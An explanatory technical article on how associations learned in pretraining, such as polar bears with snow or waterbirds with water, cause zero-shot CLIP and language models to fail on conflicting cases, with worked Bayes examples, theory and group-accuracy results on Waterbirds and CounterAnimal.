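# How associations learned in pretraining make zero-shot models fail, and what this does to benchmark scores

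## Zero-shot use, associations and shortcuts

CLIP models label a photograph by choosing the caption that fits it best from a written list. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) reports that one CLIP model correctly identified polar bears in about 98 per cent of photographs taken on snow, but in only 71 per cent of those taken on grass. The study excluded photographs in which something blocked the view of the animal, so obstructed views don't explain the gap.

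At least some of these errors probably come from the model's training pictures. People mostly photograph polar bears on snow, so snow helped the model match these photographs with their captions, and it learned to associate the captions with snow as well as with the animal. When a polar bear is on grass, part of what the model matches is missing, and a caption for something else can score higher.

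Failures of this kind are typical of zero-shot use, in which a model gets only a description of the task, with no labelled examples and no further training. The model can rely only on associations from pretraining, which give the right answer in most cases of the task and err in the same direction in the rest.

### How a model answers without examples

Pretraining is training on a very large general dataset before anyone has chosen a particular task. For the original CLIP, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, collected 400 million images from the internet with their accompanying text. The model has an image part and a text part, and each turns its input into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents a direction in space. The cosine of the angle between two embeddings measures how similar they are. Each training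 step takes 32,768 image-text pairs and adjusts both parts of the model so that each image's embedding moves towards that of its own text and away from those of the other texts in the batch. Nothing in the procedure marks which part of the picture the text refers to, so if snow helps to match an image to its text, the model learns to use the snow.

To put CLIP to a new task, the user writes one caption for each possible label. This text is the prompt, and the default wording of Radford and colleagues is "A photo of a {label}." The model computes an embedding $f(x)$ for the photograph and an embedding $g(t_k)$ for each caption, and returns the label whose caption is most similar:

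$$\hat{k} = \arg\max_k \; \cos\big(f(x),\, g(t_k)\big)$$

An image-text classifier uses only the total similarity between the picture and each prompt, regardless of which part of the picture it comes from. The prompt is the model's only description of the task, and small changes in wording matter. For example, the word "crane" alone could mean the bird or the machine. On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand object classes, the default wording raised accuracy by 1.3 points over the bare label. Radford and colleagues attribute this gain to the pretraining text being mostly full sentences.

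A language model is pretrained to predict the next word in a large body of text, and can then assign a probability to every possible continuation of the text it receives. If a user writes an instruction to translate English into French, followed by the word "cheese", the model writes a likely continuation. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the GPT-3 paper, uses the term zero-shot only for prompts with an instruction and no worked examples. A few-shot prompt typically contains between 10 and 100 examples. Neither kind of prompt changes the model's parameters.

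A vision-language model takes an image and a question and writes an answer. LLaVA and MiniGPT4 both join a CLIP-type image encoder to a language model, so a misleading association can come from either part. It can be in the image embedding, as with the snow, or in the language model, where "dog" is associated with "four legs" whatever the picture shows. Wang and colleagues tested both models on their animal photographs, and both were less accurate when the animals appeared on less common backgrounds.

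### Associations and accuracy by group

An association here means a statistical link between two things in the pretraining data that the model has learned. Papers also call it a prior, a bias or a spurious correlation, though a link called spurious can be real, as it is between polar bears and snow. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses pictures of birds to show that what counts as a distraction depends on the task. The background is a distraction if the task is to name the bird, but it is the evidence if the task is to name the habitat. The survey also separates links that exist in the world from those created only by how the data was collected, as when every picture of one kind of bird carries a photographer's signature. Web data can contain both.

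The bird example comes from the Waterbirds dataset. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* by combining photographs of birds with photographs of places. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Two types of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. Suppose a model associates water with waterbirds and land with landbirds. Waterbirds on water and landbirds on land are then aligned cases, in which the association gives the correct answer. The other two groups are conflicting cases, in which it gives a wrong answer. An item is aligned or conflicting only with respect to a particular association, and a photograph that conflicts with one may well be aligned with another.

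*Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022) gives the accuracy of OpenAI's CLIP in each group:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 88.3% (aligned) | 70.1% (conflicting) |
| Landbird | 90.5% (conflicting) | 99.1% (aligned) |

Accuracy drops by 18 points for waterbirds on land backgrounds and by 9 points for landbirds on water backgrounds. Most of these images are still classified correctly because the bird's appearance also affects the prediction.

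Average accuracy is the share of all test items that the model gets right. If group $g$ makes up a share $p_g$ of the test and the model's accuracy in that group is $A_g$, then

$$A_{\text{average}} = \sum_g p_g A_g, \qquad A_{\text{worst group}} = \min_g A_g$$

Worst-group accuracy is the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst. With four groups of equal size, the figures in the table give an average of 87.0 per cent. If 95 of every 100 items are aligned, and both the aligned and the conflicting items are divided evenly between the two types of bird, the average rises to 93.0 per cent. The same model's worst-group accuracy is 70.1 per cent in both cases. *Sufficient Invariant Learning for Distribution Shift* (2022), for instance, weights the four test groups by their shares of the Waterbirds training set, where most birds appear on their own background, so the conflicting cases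 hardly affect the average. A weakness of worst-group accuracy is that it covers only the groups that somebody thought to define.

### What an ordinary test cannot separate

A high average score therefore doesn't show how the model reached its answers. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen et al., 2020) provides a framework for this problem. It starts with all possible decision rules, meaning ways of going from an input to an answer. Only some of these rules fit the training data, and fewer also give correct answers on new items drawn in the same way as the training data, which is what an ordinary test checks. Of the rules that pass such a test, only some keep working when conditions change.

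The intended route to an answer is the one the test's designers meant to measure. Any other route to a correct answer is an unintended route. A shortcut is an unintended route that works on the usual test items but fails when conditions change.

Geirhos and colleagues show this with a small network trained to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures arranged in the same way. When the shapes appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to that of random guessing, because it had learned positions instead of shapes. At least three rules would have worked on pictures arranged as in training: going by shape, going by position, and counting white pixels, since the moons were smaller than the stars. Nothing in the training data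 favored shape, which people prefer because they already know what a star is.

More pictures of the same kind would not have helped, since position predicts the answer in every one of them. To tell the rules apart, we have to change the conditions so that the rules give different answers, but a test excludes only the rules that fail it. Moving the shapes exposes a network that relies on position, while one that counts white pixels still passes until the sizes vary as well. The design of the network also matters. A convolutional network looks for the same patterns all over a picture, so it could not have used position as a shortcut.

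Researchers often call such behaviour a Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to understand human language but relied on his questioners' subtle facial expressions. He could not answer when he could not see their faces.

A network may learn a shortcut for several reasons, even when it could learn the intended features. Training rewards correct labels regardless of how the network arrives at them. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, models tend to pick up whichever feature is easier to learn or less noisy in the data, and blue water can be both.

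### What changes in zero-shot use

In the star and moon experiment, the shortcut comes from the task's own training set. The same is true of a pneumonia detector that Geirhos and colleagues describe, which learned to recognise particular hospitals, for instance from a metal token visible in their X-ray scans, and combined this with how common pneumonia was at each. Such training sets can be inspected for shortcuts. In Waterbirds, counting the images is enough to find the problem, since only 56 of the 4,795 training images show a waterbird on land. Sagawa and colleagues trained an image classifier on this set in the standard way, and it reached 97.3 per cent accuracy on average but 60.0 per cent in its worst group. They then changed the training to focus on whichever group had the largest error, and added a strong penalty that kept the model from fitting the training images perfectly. Worst-group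 accuracy rose to 84.6 per cent, and average accuracy was 96.6 per cent. This method required labels for both the bird and the background on every training image.

Radford and colleagues argue that a zero-shot model should not be able to exploit links that hold only in a particular dataset, because it never trained on that dataset. Their evidence is fairly good. Models trained on ImageNet lose much of their accuracy on seven collections of images that differ from ImageNet in source or style, and zero-shot CLIP shrank this gap by up to 75 per cent. When they fitted a classifier on top of CLIP to the ImageNet training images, accuracy on ImageNet rose by 9.2 points, while average accuracy on the seven collections fell slightly. They do not claim to know whether dataset-specific links explain the gain on ImageNet.

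But they add in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit associations shared by the pretraining data and the test. The polar bear is an example, because it appears with snow both on the web and in most photographs likely to be used in a test. Wang and colleagues object that the usual test collections were designed around the faults of ImageNet models, and so could not reveal the associations that CLIP learns from other data. When they tested both kinds of model on their own photographs, the ImageNet models held up better than the CLIP models. That comparison deserves some caution, because they had used a CLIP model to choose which animals and backgrounds to include.

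The association is also hard to repair because it comes from pretraining, and CLIP's pretraining data was not collected for any particular task. Radford and colleagues roughly balanced the data by searching for 500,000 different words and phrases and keeping at most 20,000 image-text pairs for each, which stops common words from crowding out rare ones. This does not control whether the pictures found under "polar bear" show snow or grass, and nobody could balance 400 million pairs against every background, colour or setting that might matter for some later task. Learning from captions does not by itself protect a model from such associations either. Wang and colleagues trained CLIP further on pictures in which each class of object usually had its own background colour. The resulting model was no more robust than one trained on plain labels, even when the captions named the background colour.

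No stage after pretraining corrects the association for the task at hand. CLIP is used without further training. Many language models are trained further, for example through reinforcement learning from human feedback, which adjusts the model using people's judgements of answers. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) notes that this particularly improves their zero-shot ability. But this training is general and does not supply labelled examples of the user's task, so it cannot be relied on to include cases that conflict with the association.

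### Errors with other causes

Surprising scores and wrong answers can have causes other than associations. For example, a model may have seen a test item and its answer during pretraining. Memorising an item helps with that item and its close copies, whereas an association affects every item of its kind, including photographs taken after pretraining. Radford and colleagues searched for duplicates between CLIP's pretraining data and 35 test sets. They found a median overlap of 2.2 per cent, and the largest gain in accuracy they detected was 0.6 points, but they could not check how many duplicates the search had missed.

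A missing ability is harder to distinguish from a misleading association. CLIP is poor at counting objects in synthetic scenes and at judging the distance to the nearest car, whatever the pictures contain. A missing ability causes errors on all kinds of pictures when no association applies, but an association can hide it. For example, a model that cannot count legs will still answer "four" for nearly every dog, and be right. The effect of an association is clearer in a test with two labels, where random guessing would be right half the time. *Spurious Feature Eraser* (2024) had CLIP sort pictures into spiders and crabs, and it was right only about 42 per cent of the time for spiders on a beach. CLIP did worse on this group than on any other in the test, so a general leaning towards "crab" cannot be the whole explanation, and the beach very probably played a part.

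If a concept is rare in the pretraining data, the model has trouble recognising it in every setting. CLIP scored more than 10 points below a simple classifier trained on labelled examples on two collections, one of flower species and one of aircraft models, and Radford and colleagues suspect that the pretraining data contained too little about such subjects. The model recognises polar bears reliably on snow, so they must be common enough in the data, but they rarely appear there on grass, which is why the association with snow is so strong.

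Researchers disagree about how much of the drop the background explains, even for the animal photographs. Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi (2025), in *Concept Regions Matter*, blocked out parts of each picture in turn to find which parts a CLIP model relied on. They attributed only about 6 per cent of errors to the background in pictures with a usual background, and 7 per cent in pictures with an unusual one. Far more often, the model had relied on the animal but confused it with a similar one, such as a jaguar with a cheetah. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) likewise finds that for some CLIP models the drop stays nearly the same under a method meant to separate the object from its surroundings. Yet when Agarwal and colleagues used an image-editing model to put objects from 33 classes against new backgrounds, accuracy fell by 24 points on average and by more than 50 for some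 classes, though the editing may have caused some of that fall. Grass could also tip a close decision between two similar animals even when the model relies mainly on the animal, and a method that assigns each error to one region would miss this. The background is probably one of several causes of the drop.

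## How an association decides a prediction

A rule that relies on the background can be the best possible on average and still fail on every conflicting case. An example with invented numbers shows how.

### The best rule on average

Suppose a collection of photographs has equal numbers of waterbirds and landbirds. Water appears behind 95 per cent of the waterbirds and 5 per cent of the landbirds, so a water background favours "waterbird" by odds of 19 to 1, and a land background favours "landbird" by the same odds. The bird's shape points to the right class in 80 per cent of the photographs, which gives odds of 4 to 1. Within each class the two cues are independent, so the shape points to the wrong class equally often on water and on land.

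Bayes' rule combines the cues by multiplying their odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{waterbird}\mid\text{cues})}{P(\text{landbird}\mid\text{cues})}=\frac{P(\text{waterbird})}{P(\text{landbird})}\times\frac{P(\text{background}\mid\text{waterbird})}{P(\text{background}\mid\text{landbird})}\times\frac{P(\text{shape}\mid\text{waterbird})}{P(\text{shape}\mid\text{landbird})}$$

The classes are equally common, so the first factor on the right is 1. If a photograph shows water and the shape points to "waterbird", the odds are 19 × 4, or 76 to 1, in favour of "waterbird". If the shape points to "landbird" instead, the odds are 19 × ¼, or 4.75 to 1, still in favour of "waterbird". Changing the shape lowers the probability of "waterbird" from 99 to 83 per cent but doesn't change the answer. The same happens on land with the classes swapped, so the combined rule always predicts the class that matches the background.

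| Test photographs | Share of conflicting cases | Combined rule | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like the pretraining data | 5% | 95% | 80% |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| Conflicting cases only | 100% | 0% | 80% |

No rule that uses only these two cues can score above 95 per cent on photographs like those in the pretraining data, so training that rewards average accuracy on such data will favour the background. Shape would have to be right more than 95 per cent of the time to override the background. If a share $q$ of the test items conflicts with the association, the combined rule scores $1-q$, so it beats shape alone when fewer than one item in five conflicts.

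Real models fail less completely. CLIP still recognised 70.1 per cent of the waterbirds on land, which can happen if the bird's shape is a more reliable cue in some photographs than in others. Suppose that half of the photographs in the example show the bird clearly, and that shape is right 99 per cent of the time in these and 61 per cent of the time in the rest, so that it still averages 80 per cent. The best rule now follows shape in the clear photographs, where its odds of being right are 99 to 1 against 19 to 1 for the background, and follows the background in the others. This rule scores 97 per cent on photographs like the pretraining data and 49.5 per cent on conflicting cases. On a balanced test it scores 74.5 per cent, still below the 80 per cent for shape alone. Its failures are concentrated in the photographs where the bird is hard to see.

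### What a zero-shot model estimates

The combined rule requires knowing how often each background occurs with each label, but a zero-shot model has no labels from the task to learn this from. *A Generalization Theory for Zero-Shot Prediction* (Mehta and Harchaoui, 2025) works out what such a model estimates instead. The theory uses three probability distributions: $Q$ for the pretraining images and captions, $P$ for the test images and labels, and $\rho$ for the prompts, which link each label to one or more captions.

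Let $X$ be an image, $Z$ a caption and $Y$ a label, and let $r(Y)$ be 1 for a waterbird and 0 for a landbird. The direct predictor $\eta_\star$ is the probability that a photograph shows a waterbird, given how birds and backgrounds go together in the test itself. The indirect predictor $\eta_\rho$ goes through the captions:

$$\eta_\star(x)=\mathbb{E}_P[r(Y)\mid X=x],\qquad \eta_\rho(x)=\mathbb{E}_Q[g_\rho(Z)\mid X=x],\qquad g_\rho(z)=\mathbb{E}_\rho[r(Y)\mid Z=z]$$

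Here $g_\rho(z)$ is the probability, computed from the prompts, that caption $z$ stands for "waterbird". The indirect predictor averages this probability over the captions that a photograph like $x$ tends to have in the pretraining data. It uses no statistics from the test.

The link between images and captions enters through a ratio that Mehta and Harchaoui call the information density:

$$R(x,z)=\frac{q(x,z)}{q(x)\,q(z)}$$

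The numerator is how often image $x$ and caption $z$ occur together in pretraining, and the denominator is how often they would do so if captions were assigned to images at random. A value of 1 means the caption and the image are unrelated. Mehta and Harchaoui prove that a weighted product of an image embedding and a text embedding can approximate $R$ as closely as one likes if the embeddings are long enough. Uchiyama, Yanagi and colleagues (2025), in *CLIP-like Model as a Foundational Density Ratio Estimator*, reach a similar result from CLIP's training objective. In their account, the scaled similarity score equals the logarithm of $R$ plus a term that is the same for every caption of a given image, so the caption with the highest similarity also has the highest $R$.

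In the bird example, suppose that every pretraining caption names the bird correctly and mentions nothing else. Photographs with water in the background and a bird whose shape suggests "landbird" make up 19 per cent of the waterbird photographs, 4 per cent of the landbird photographs and 11.5 per cent of the whole collection. For such a photograph, $R$ is therefore 0.19/0.115, or 1.65, for the caption "waterbird", and 0.04/0.115, or 0.35, for "landbird". The ratio between them is 4.75, the same odds as before, so a model that had learned $R$ perfectly would still call the bird a waterbird.

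### Prompt bias and residual dependence

The indirect predictor can differ from the direct one for two reasons, and Mehta and Harchaoui bound the difference by a sum of two terms. For labels coded as 0 and 1 the bound is

$$\|\eta_\rho-\eta_\star\|^2\;\le\;2\underbrace{\|g_\rho-g_P\|^2}_{\text{prompt bias}}\;+\;2\underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{P}\big[I(X;Y\mid Z)\big]}_{\text{residual dependence}}$$

The squared double bars denote the mean squared difference over the test data. Test images usually come without captions, so the theory assumes each has one, related to the image in the same way as in pretraining. Prompt bias is the difference between what a caption means according to the prompts ($g_\rho$) and what it implies about the true test labels ($g_P$). Residual dependence measures how much information the image adds about the label once the caption is known. For example, if many captions are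 "a bird by the lake", they omit the species, which the bird's shape in the image can help identify.

In the bird example, both terms are zero on test photographs that look like the pretraining data. The captions name the birds correctly, the prompts use those names in the same sense, and the captions leave out nothing about the label. The direct and indirect predictors agree, and both score 95 per cent.

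On the balanced test, the photographs have the same captions as before, but the captions often no longer match the labels. Suppose the imagined caption depends only on the photograph, which Mehta and Harchaoui allow and describe as the least favourable case for zero-shot prediction. Then only 55 per cent of the photographs with the caption "waterbird" show a waterbird, whereas under the prompts this caption implies a waterbird with certainty. The prompt bias is $(1-0.55)^2$, or about 0.20. Shape still distinguishes waterbirds from landbirds among photographs with the same caption, so the residual dependence is about 0.35.

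The name "prompt bias" can mislead here, because the change is in which backgrounds appear with which birds, and nothing is wrong with the wording of the prompts. With only two captions available, no rewording would make shape count for more than background, since every photograph with water is more likely to have the caption "waterbird" than any photograph without water. Adding captions such as "a landbird on the water" would leave more room for correction.

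In this example, the bound is about 1.1, while the actual mean squared difference between the two predictors is 0.21. A squared difference between two probabilities can never exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing here. It shows where an error can come from, but a large value does not mean the model will make many mistakes.

A trained model only approximates the indirect predictor, which Mehta and Harchaoui count as a further error. This error shrinks as the numbers of pretraining pairs and prompts grow, but it can stay large if the test images are unlike the pretraining images. Under one of their two estimation methods, it also grows when prompts are worded unlike the pretraining captions. This fits the gain that Radford and colleagues found from writing prompts as full sentences. More pretraining data of the same kind therefore brings the model closer to the indirect predictor, but does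 not reduce the gap between the indirect and direct predictors. The exact rates at which the error shrinks hold for kernel methods, which are better understood mathematically than neural networks.

Mehta and Harchaoui tested both terms. In a simulation, they replaced images and captions with random vectors. They kept the direct predictor fixed and varied how much the image revealed about the label beyond what the caption did. As this residual dependence fell towards zero, models trained with CLIP's objective and with another common objective, VICReg, approached the direct predictor's accuracy.

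For prompt bias, they used ImageNet photographs that still had their original Flickr captions. They took real captions of other photographs in each class as prompts for that class. About ten captions per class were enough to beat 18 standard templates, and with around a hundred the gain reached almost 15 points in one case. Both terms evidently matter for accuracy, but neither experiment compared usual with unusual backgrounds. Real captions might strengthen an association, since people who describe a waterbird may well mention the lake.

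### Why contrastive training favours the background

CLIP's training is contrastive, meaning that it sets matching pairs of images and captions against mismatched ones. In *SAGE*, Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace the association between "landbird" and land backgrounds to captions that name only the bird, much as captions for polar bears came to match snow. They also prove that a model with such an association leans towards the wrong class, but they assume that the correct caption has a probability close to zero given the image, which is nearly the conclusion itself.

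*Prompting is a Double-Edged Sword* (Setlur, Garg and colleagues, 2024) derives the effect from a contrastive objective. Its simplified model represents an image as a number $x_r$ for the bird, a number $x_c$ for the background, and further numbers that are pure noise. The background number is exactly +1 or −1. The bird number is +1 or −1 plus random noise of size $\sigma_r$, so it is a less reliable signal. Bird and background match with probability $p$ in both pretraining and the test. There are only four captions, two that name the type of bird and two that name the background.

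The objective rewards embeddings in which images with the same caption lie close together and images with different captions lie far apart. Images with water all have the same background number, while images of waterbirds are scattered because of the noise, so the background separates the groups more cleanly. Most images of waterbirds are also images of water, and as a result the best solution gives "waterbird" and "water" the same text embedding. When both encoders are linear, the zero-shot classifier for the bird decides by the sign of

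$$\frac{\sin\theta}{\sqrt{\sigma_r^2+1}}\,x_r+\cos\theta\,x_c$$

where $\theta$ is an angle of order $1/(p\,\sigma_r^2)$. As the noise in the bird number grows, $\theta$ shrinks and nearly all the weight moves to the background. With enough noise, Setlur and colleagues prove, this classifier does worse than random guessing on the worst group, even with unlimited pretraining data. The zero-shot classifier for the background makes few errors in any group.

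In the worked example, the model relied on the background because it was the more accurate cue. In the theorem, the training objective also favours the background because it is less noisy, and the captions for bird and background end up with identical text embeddings. But the theorem assumes a very small world. The identical embeddings make the bird and background classifiers the same function, so exactly one of them is right whenever bird and background conflict, and their accuracies in a conflicting group must add up to 100 per cent.

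CLIP does not behave like this. Setlur and colleagues tested a CLIP model on Waterbirds and found that it identified the background correctly at least 90.6 per cent of the time in every group, and the bird at least 59.4 per cent of the time. These figures add up to 150, so the model must distinguish "waterbird" from "water" to a considerable degree. But Ye and colleagues measured only 27.6 per cent in the worst group for a large CLIP model on the same dataset, well below random guessing. Different prompts may explain the difference. The theory correctly predicts the direction of the error but cannot predict its size.

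Setlur and colleagues' finding on model size fits the theory better. They compared three CLIP models on Waterbirds and found that the gap between average and worst-group accuracy narrowed with model size when the models classified the background, but not when they classified the bird. However, a linear classifier trained on labeled embeddings to do well on the worst group was more accurate with embeddings from larger models. The embeddings therefore contain more information about the bird than the zero-shot prompts use, whereas in the simplified model the bird and background features are almost inseparable. Some proposed repairs exploit this extra information by removing the background component from the embedding.

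### Probable answers in language models

A language model chooses among possible outputs, and some outputs are common in text whatever the input. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, use Bayes' rule to show why this matters:

$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output})$$

$P(\text{output})$ is how probable the output is as text in general, and $P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})$ measures how well it fits the input. A model that selects the most probable continuation has to trade off these two factors.

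Many tasks have only one correct answer, so general probability should be irrelevant to them. In the cipher rot-13, for example, each letter stands for the one 13 places away in the alphabet, so a message can be decoded in only one way. Every other output has a fit of zero, which no general probability can make up for. But McCoy and colleagues argue that a trained model is unlikely to have learned the fit perfectly. It will give some wrong outputs a small fit instead of zero, and general probability can then decide which output the model produces.

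Suppose a message decodes to "The cat sat on the hat". The model decodes the cipher fairly well, but not well enough to rule out the more familiar ending, "mat".

| Candidate ending | General probability | Fit to the input | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| "hat" (correct) | 0.001 | 0.90 | 0.0009 |
| "mat" (wrong) | 0.050 | 0.03 | 0.0015 |

The correct sentence fits the input 30 times better, but the wrong one is 50 times more common. If these are the only candidates, the model gives "mat" a probability of 62.5 per cent and answers wrongly. It would answer correctly if it decoded the cipher a little better, so that the fit of "mat" fell below 0.018. Messages that do end in "mat" are aligned cases, and the model would get them right even if it decoded the cipher poorly.

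McCoy and colleagues expect the probability of the input to matter less than the probability of the output. A model may handle rare input badly because it saw little of it in training, but only when the task depends on having seen such input. The probability of the output can matter whenever the model is at all uncertain. They tested these predictions on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with eleven tasks, and both models did better when the correct answer was probable text.

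They use Bayes' rule to describe the problem that a language model is trained to solve. A model that solves it well should behave as if it weighed both factors, whether or not it computes them separately. Their analysis covers only next-word prediction, not the later training on instructions and human preferences. They suspect that this later stage shapes a model less because it is much shorter, but they did not test this. They argue only that an improbable answer is harder for the model than a probable one. The model may still produce the improbable answer, and a prompt that asks for step-by-step work may raise accuracy on both.

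According to Uchiyama and colleagues, an image-text classifier's score instead reflects $P(\text{caption}\mid\text{image})$ divided by $P(\text{caption})$, so a caption gains nothing from merely being common. If the two endings were captions and the coded message were the image, this score would select "hat", because only the fit would count. The snow behind a polar bear misleads CLIP in another way. The association is part of the fit between image and caption, so dividing by $P(\text{caption})$ does not remove it.

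A vision-language model that writes its answers is susceptible to both effects. Suppose that, given only the question of how many legs a dog has, "four" is 99 times more probable than "five", and that a picture of a five-legged dog multiplies the odds of "five" over "four" by 20. "Four" is still about 5 times more probable, so the model will give that answer even though it might detect the fifth leg quite well.

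### From the theory to real models

These arguments show that a model can fail on conflicting cases without any fault in its training procedure. Whether a particular model fails for this reason depends on quantities the theory does not supply, above all how often the two things occur together in the pretraining data and how reliably the model detects the intended feature. In the worked example, the background decides the prediction because its odds are 19 to 1, compared with 4 to 1 for the shape. If water were behind only 70 per cent of the waterbirds and 30 per cent of the landbirds, the odds from the background would be 2.3 to 1, and the shape would always decide under the same rule.

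Some image collections may be closer to this second case. *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (2026) reports tests on Spawrious, a dataset of four dog breeds against six kinds of background, such as desert, jungle and snow. The pairing of breeds with backgrounds changes between the training and test sets. CLIP, which needs no training set, had the best overall results of the methods compared. The paper attributes the good performance of such models to dogs being very common in pretraining data and to these breeds having no strong link to particular backgrounds there, unlike the birds in Waterbirds. Both explanations fit the theory, since the first strengthens the intended cue and the second weakens the association, but the result does not show how much each contributes.

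The assumption that captions relate to test images as they did to pretraining images is plausible for ordinary photographs. It is less plausible for the Waterbirds images, which are composites, because pretraining may have included few pictures like them. Part of a model's error on such images could come from the editing, which the bird example does not account for.

Agarwal and colleagues warn that a drop in accuracy can have another cause even when it occurs exactly where the theory predicts. In the version of the example with clear and unclear photographs, the combined rule scored 49.5 per cent on conflicting cases. A model that ignored the background would get the same score if birds on unusual backgrounds were photographed from further away, so that their shapes indicated the correct label only 49.5 per cent of the time. The two models' wrong answers can differ only when there are more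 than two labels, because with two there is only one wrong answer to give. With more labels, reliance on the background should produce the label that usually goes with that background, while poor visibility should spread the errors over birds that look similar.

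## Accuracy measured group by group

If a model relies on an association for some of its predictions, it should be less accurate on cases that conflict with the association than on cases that match it. The most direct way to check is to sort test images by what surrounds the object and measure accuracy separately for each group.

### Waterbirds

Sagawa and colleagues made the Waterbirds images by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or land, so they could choose how often each kind of bird appeared on each background. They deliberately skewed the training set to study models that learn from such data. Zero-shot CLIP is not trained on that set, so its errors on the test images must come from its pretraining or from something about the pasted images.

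CLIP comes in many versions, with names such as ViT-B/32 that describe the part that processes images. The letter gives the size of the network, from B (base) through L and H up to bigG, and the number gives the width in pixels of the square patches it splits each image into. Without any training on Waterbirds, ViT-B/32 scores 80.7 per cent on average but 27.9 per cent in its worst group, well below random guessing.

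Zhang and Ré (2022), in *Contrastive Adapters for Foundation Model Group Robustness*, compared average and worst-group accuracy for 11 pretrained models on nine tests. For one of them, CLIP ResNet-50, the gap on four of the tests ranged from 8 to 81 points:

| Test | What separates the groups within a class | Average | Worst group | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA (hair colour) | Gender | 81.9% | 74.0% | 7.9 |
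| CIFAR-10.02 | Which of two datasets the image came from | 69.9% | 39.1% | 30.8 |
| Waterbirds | Background | 92.2% | 36.6% | 55.6 |
| Living-17 | Kind of animal, such as gibbon or gorilla for "ape" | 86.7% | 6.0% | 80.7 |

The largest gap is on Living-17. (The paper's introduction lists the 6.0 per cent under CelebA, but its table of results lists it under Living-17.) A model can fail on a Living-17 group simply because it does not connect the class name with that animal, so a gap between groups does not by itself show that an association caused it. Waterbirds gives better evidence, because its makers varied the background independently of the bird.

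The worst Waterbirds group can have at most about an eighth of the weight in the 92.2 per cent average, since the average would be below 85 per cent if all four groups were weighted equally.

CLIP's measured accuracy on its worst Waterbirds group ranges from 27.6 per cent in Ye and colleagues' study to 70.1 per cent in *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models*. The studies used different CLIP models and prompts. All of them found a drop in accuracy, but no single figure represents how strongly CLIP relies on backgrounds.

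### Photographs sorted by background

Wang and colleagues built their dataset, CounterAnimal, from photographs without any pasting. They searched iNaturalist, a wildlife photo-sharing site, for animals that are also ImageNet classes, and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs of each. They removed pictures that were mislabelled, damaged or ambiguous, and those in which the animal did not fill most of the frame. Then they labelled each background by hand as one of 14 kinds, such as snow, grass, sky or tree.

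The final sorting used a ViT-B/32 pretrained on LAION-400M, a public collection of web images and captions. The model classified each photograph by choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet class names. An animal stayed in the dataset only if the model's accuracy differed by more than five points between backgrounds. The background with the highest accuracy became the animal's easy group, and the one with the lowest became its hard group. This left 45 animals, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs.

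The model's accuracy on polar bears fell from 97.62 per cent on snow to 70.91 per cent on grass, a drop of 26.7 points. The drop was larger for some other animals. The model recognised 88 per cent of vultures against the sky but 42 per cent of those in trees, and 57 per cent of dung beetles on earth but 17 per cent of those on a person's hand. Across all 45 animals, it scored 67.1 per cent on the easy groups and 37.0 per cent on the hard ones.

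The sorting used only the model's accuracy, and nobody counted how often each animal appears with each background in the pretraining data. It is plausible that vultures appear there mostly against the sky, but for CounterAnimal as a whole, it is an assumption that the easy backgrounds are also the usual ones.

Using the same model to choose the groups and to measure the drop exaggerates the drop. Suppose a model is right 70 per cent of the time on each of two backgrounds, and its accuracy is measured on 150 photographs of each. That is close to the average group size in CounterAnimal. The two measured accuracies would differ by more than five points about a third of the time, purely by chance. The procedure would then keep the animal and label the background with the higher accuracy easy.

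Models that weren't used to choose the groups give fairer evidence. OpenAI's ViT-B/32, which was trained on different data, was less accurate on the hard background for 43 of the 45 animals. Its average drop was 23.5 points, compared with 30.2 for the model used to choose the groups. Chance in a single model can't explain such a consistent result, although some of the hard photographs may be difficult for any model. The drop for polar bears varies much more between models. It is 27 points in the model used to choose the groups, 20 in a ViT-B/16 and 9 in a ViT-L/14 pretrained on the same data, and 6 in OpenAI's ViT-B/32.

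### The comparison with ImageNet models

The ImageNet models that Wang and colleagues tested had learned from labelled examples of the same 1,000 classes. Most of them had smaller drops than most CLIP models:

| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (chose the groups) | LAION-400M | 67.1% | 37.0% | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's collection | 69.1% | 45.6% | 23.5 |
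| CLIP ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's collection | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, filtered for quality | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8% | 64.4% | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0% | 75.0% | 10.0 |
| ConvNext-L | ImageNet | 89.1% | 81.5% | 7.7 |

The choice of groups favours the ImageNet models, because the test is built from one CLIP model's weak spots and other CLIP models share many of them. CLIP might well score higher on a test built the same way from an ImageNet model's errors.

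Wang and colleagues wanted a test that targets CLIP, as the older tests target ImageNet models. This design supports well the claim that CLIP has weaknesses the older tests miss, but not the general claim that ImageNet models rely less on backgrounds than CLIP does, because nobody chose the backgrounds most likely to mislead ImageNet models.

Differences in overall accuracy explain only part of the gap between CLIP and ImageNet models. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 and the ImageNet ViT-B/16 are about equally accurate on the easy photographs, but the CLIP model loses 15 points on the hard ones, while the ImageNet model loses 10. The difference nearly disappears when the CLIP model's pretraining data is filtered, as it does between the last CLIP model in the table and ConvNext-L.

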